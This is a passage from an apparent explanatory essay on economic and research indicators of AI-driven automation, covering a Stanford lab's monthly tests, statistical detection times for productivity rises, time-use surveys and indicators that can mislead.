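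The Stanford lab now updates a version of these tests every month. It kept three of the six signs. It dropped two because they were too difficult to measure regularly, and a third, capital growing faster than output, because AI could push the ratio of capital to output up or down. The ratio would rise if companies built huge numbers of data centres before AI raised output much, and fall later if each machine produced far more. Five of the lab's 12 indicators track the three signs it kept. The other seven are new and include real interest rates, output growth and electricity generation.

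For each indicator, the lab fitted a trend to data up to 2019, usually starting in 1997. It then simulated what would have happened if the trend had stopped in 2010 and only ordinary fluctuations had continued. An indicator counts as strong evidence of a transformation if its latest yearly average is higher than 95% of the simulations, and as mild evidence if it is higher than 80% of them.

On 1 July 2026, two of the 12 indicators gave strong evidence of a transformation, four gave mild evidence and six were neutral, including growth in output and both measures of productivity growth. The lab saw "no decisive evidence" of one. Six indicators gave at least mild evidence, whereas about two or three would have done so by chance if nothing had changed since 2010. But several of the indicators overlap, and three of those six measure the importance of software or information equipment.

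The two strong indicators were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock. The lab describes both as continuing their historical rise. Because its method compares them with a trend that stopped in 2010, an old trend that continues can count as strong evidence. That may be a sensible way to track a slow transformation, but a visible shift would require a break from the old trend.

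### Could a company grow just by buying more computing?

Two of the lab's new indicators trace how much of each dollar spent on a product pays workers and how much pays the owners of capital, both at the company that sells the product and at all its suppliers. If the whole dollar went to capital, machines could make more machines without human labour. The share going to capital in electronics was flat or slightly falling in July 2026, so the data showed no movement toward that point.

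A company that could grow quickly just by buying more computing power would be an early sign of automation. Normally, extra equipment adds less and less output unless a company also hires people to use it. In models of explosive growth, this limit disappears because capital can do the work of people.

Suppose a translation company doubles its computing without hiring anyone. If AI assists the translators, they soon have as many tools as they can use, so the company might translate only 10% more. If AI does the translating, the company might translate twice as much. The number of documents translated is a better measure than revenue, because prices would fall if every translation company did the same.

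AI companies are a poor place to look for this sign because computing is much of what they sell, so buying more of it can raise their revenue without any automation. Growing companies also tend to buy more computing, so the growth may have caused the purchase. The best evidence would come from companies that sell something else and gained access to more computing for a reason unrelated to their growth, such as a supplier lifting a limit.

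The price of computing may also be an indicator. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that prices might be trending up, as they should if AI software improves quickly relative to the supply of chips. Each chip can then do more valuable work, so companies will pay more to use it. A chip shortage for any other reason would also raise prices.

### How long would a change take to show?

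Productivity growth is at the bottom of the table because it varies so much from year to year. Suppose growth usually scatters around its average by 2 percentage points. An average over *n* years is then uncertain by 2/√*n* points, which is its standard error. A rise is reasonably clear once it is two standard errors above the old average. For a rise of *d* points, this takes

n = (4/d)²

years. A rise of 1 point needs about 16 years, but a rise of 5 points needs only one.

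These figures depend on knowing the old average exactly. If we estimate it from only 30 years of earlier data, a 1-point rise takes about 34 years to become distinguishable from chance variation, and a half-point rise never does.

| Rise in growth | Years needed if the old average is certain | Years needed with 30 years of earlier data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 points | 64 | Never |
| 1 point | 16 | About 34 |
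| 2 points | 4 | About 5 |
| 5 points | 1 | 1 |

Even these times are optimistic. At that point the typical result only just reaches two standard errors, so about half of results would still fall short by chance.

Productivity figures alone would not reveal the gradual half-point rise in Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, even though AI would keep taking over tasks throughout the period. Explosive growth would show up in them almost immediately, but they are nearly useless for detecting the smaller gains that might come before it.

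Time-use surveys can detect change much faster because they cover many people. Suppose surveyors ask a new sample of 1,000 biologists each year how long they spend on data analysis, and the answers have a standard deviation of eight hours. The difference between two yearly averages then has a standard error of about 0.36 hours, so a fall of two hours would be detectable after one year.

Something else might have affected all biologists that year, so surveyors would need several earlier surveys to know how much the average normally changes. This makes it important to start soon, because a survey that begins after agents have spread can track later changes but can't measure what the working week was like before.

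### Indicators that can mislead

Paper counts can rise because LLMs make it easier to write papers with little in them. Measures of content can also mislead. Bekkerman and colleagues traced much of an apparent loss of topic diversity to standard passages in biomedical papers. Counts of verified results are harder to inflate, but a group can still raise its count by choosing easier problems. Setting the list of problems in advance, as Epoch AI did with the Erdős problems, helps prevent this.

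Companies' own measures need an outside check and a careful conversion into research output. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, points out that Anthropic's eightfold rise in merged code per person doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Every model he tried still gives a more than twofold gain in a researcher's total output, assuming the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, since agents can write a lot of unnecessary code. Kwa also says that some of his colleagues disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

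### Which readings would be hard to explain?

Each indicator in the table could be explained by something other than automation, but the explanations differ, so several indicators together can be much more convincing than any one alone. For example, three years of records from 200 computational biology groups with steady funding might show that people's time on data analysis fell from ten hours a week to one while the groups completed more analyses. Outsiders who sampled the logs might find that people stepped in less and less on day-long tasks of the same difficulty. Groups with agents might also hire fewer analysts than similar groups without agents, and produce more results per researcher that other laboratories could reproduce.

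Without automation, it would be hard to explain why research groups were hiring fewer people and spending less time on analysis while their agents finished more tasks and other laboratories reproduced more of their findings. A funding cut could reduce hiring, but it wouldn't increase the number of reproducible results. Wasteful use of agents could increase the number of finished tasks in the logs, but other laboratories wouldn't be able to reproduce more of the groups' findings. A popular new topic might produce more results, but people would probably spend more time on analysis.

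If hours fell sharply but reproducible results per researcher stayed flat, AI might have automated tasks that weren't holding research back. Results could still jump later, once AI took over the last bottleneck task. Chan and colleagues note that automating that last task might barely change the measured share of automated tasks. Progress could also speed up before automation was complete, and METR criticised Anthropic for overlooking this possibility in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

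The opposite combination would count against automation being near. Suppose capable agents had been cheap and widely available for five years, and most groups used them every day. If people still spent ten hours a week on analysis, intervened in the agents' work just as often on tasks of the same difficulty, and produced no more reproducible results than before, slow adoption could no longer explain the lack of change. The evidence would be strongest if the same were true of laboratories and companies founded after agents arrived, which would have had no old routines to reorganise.
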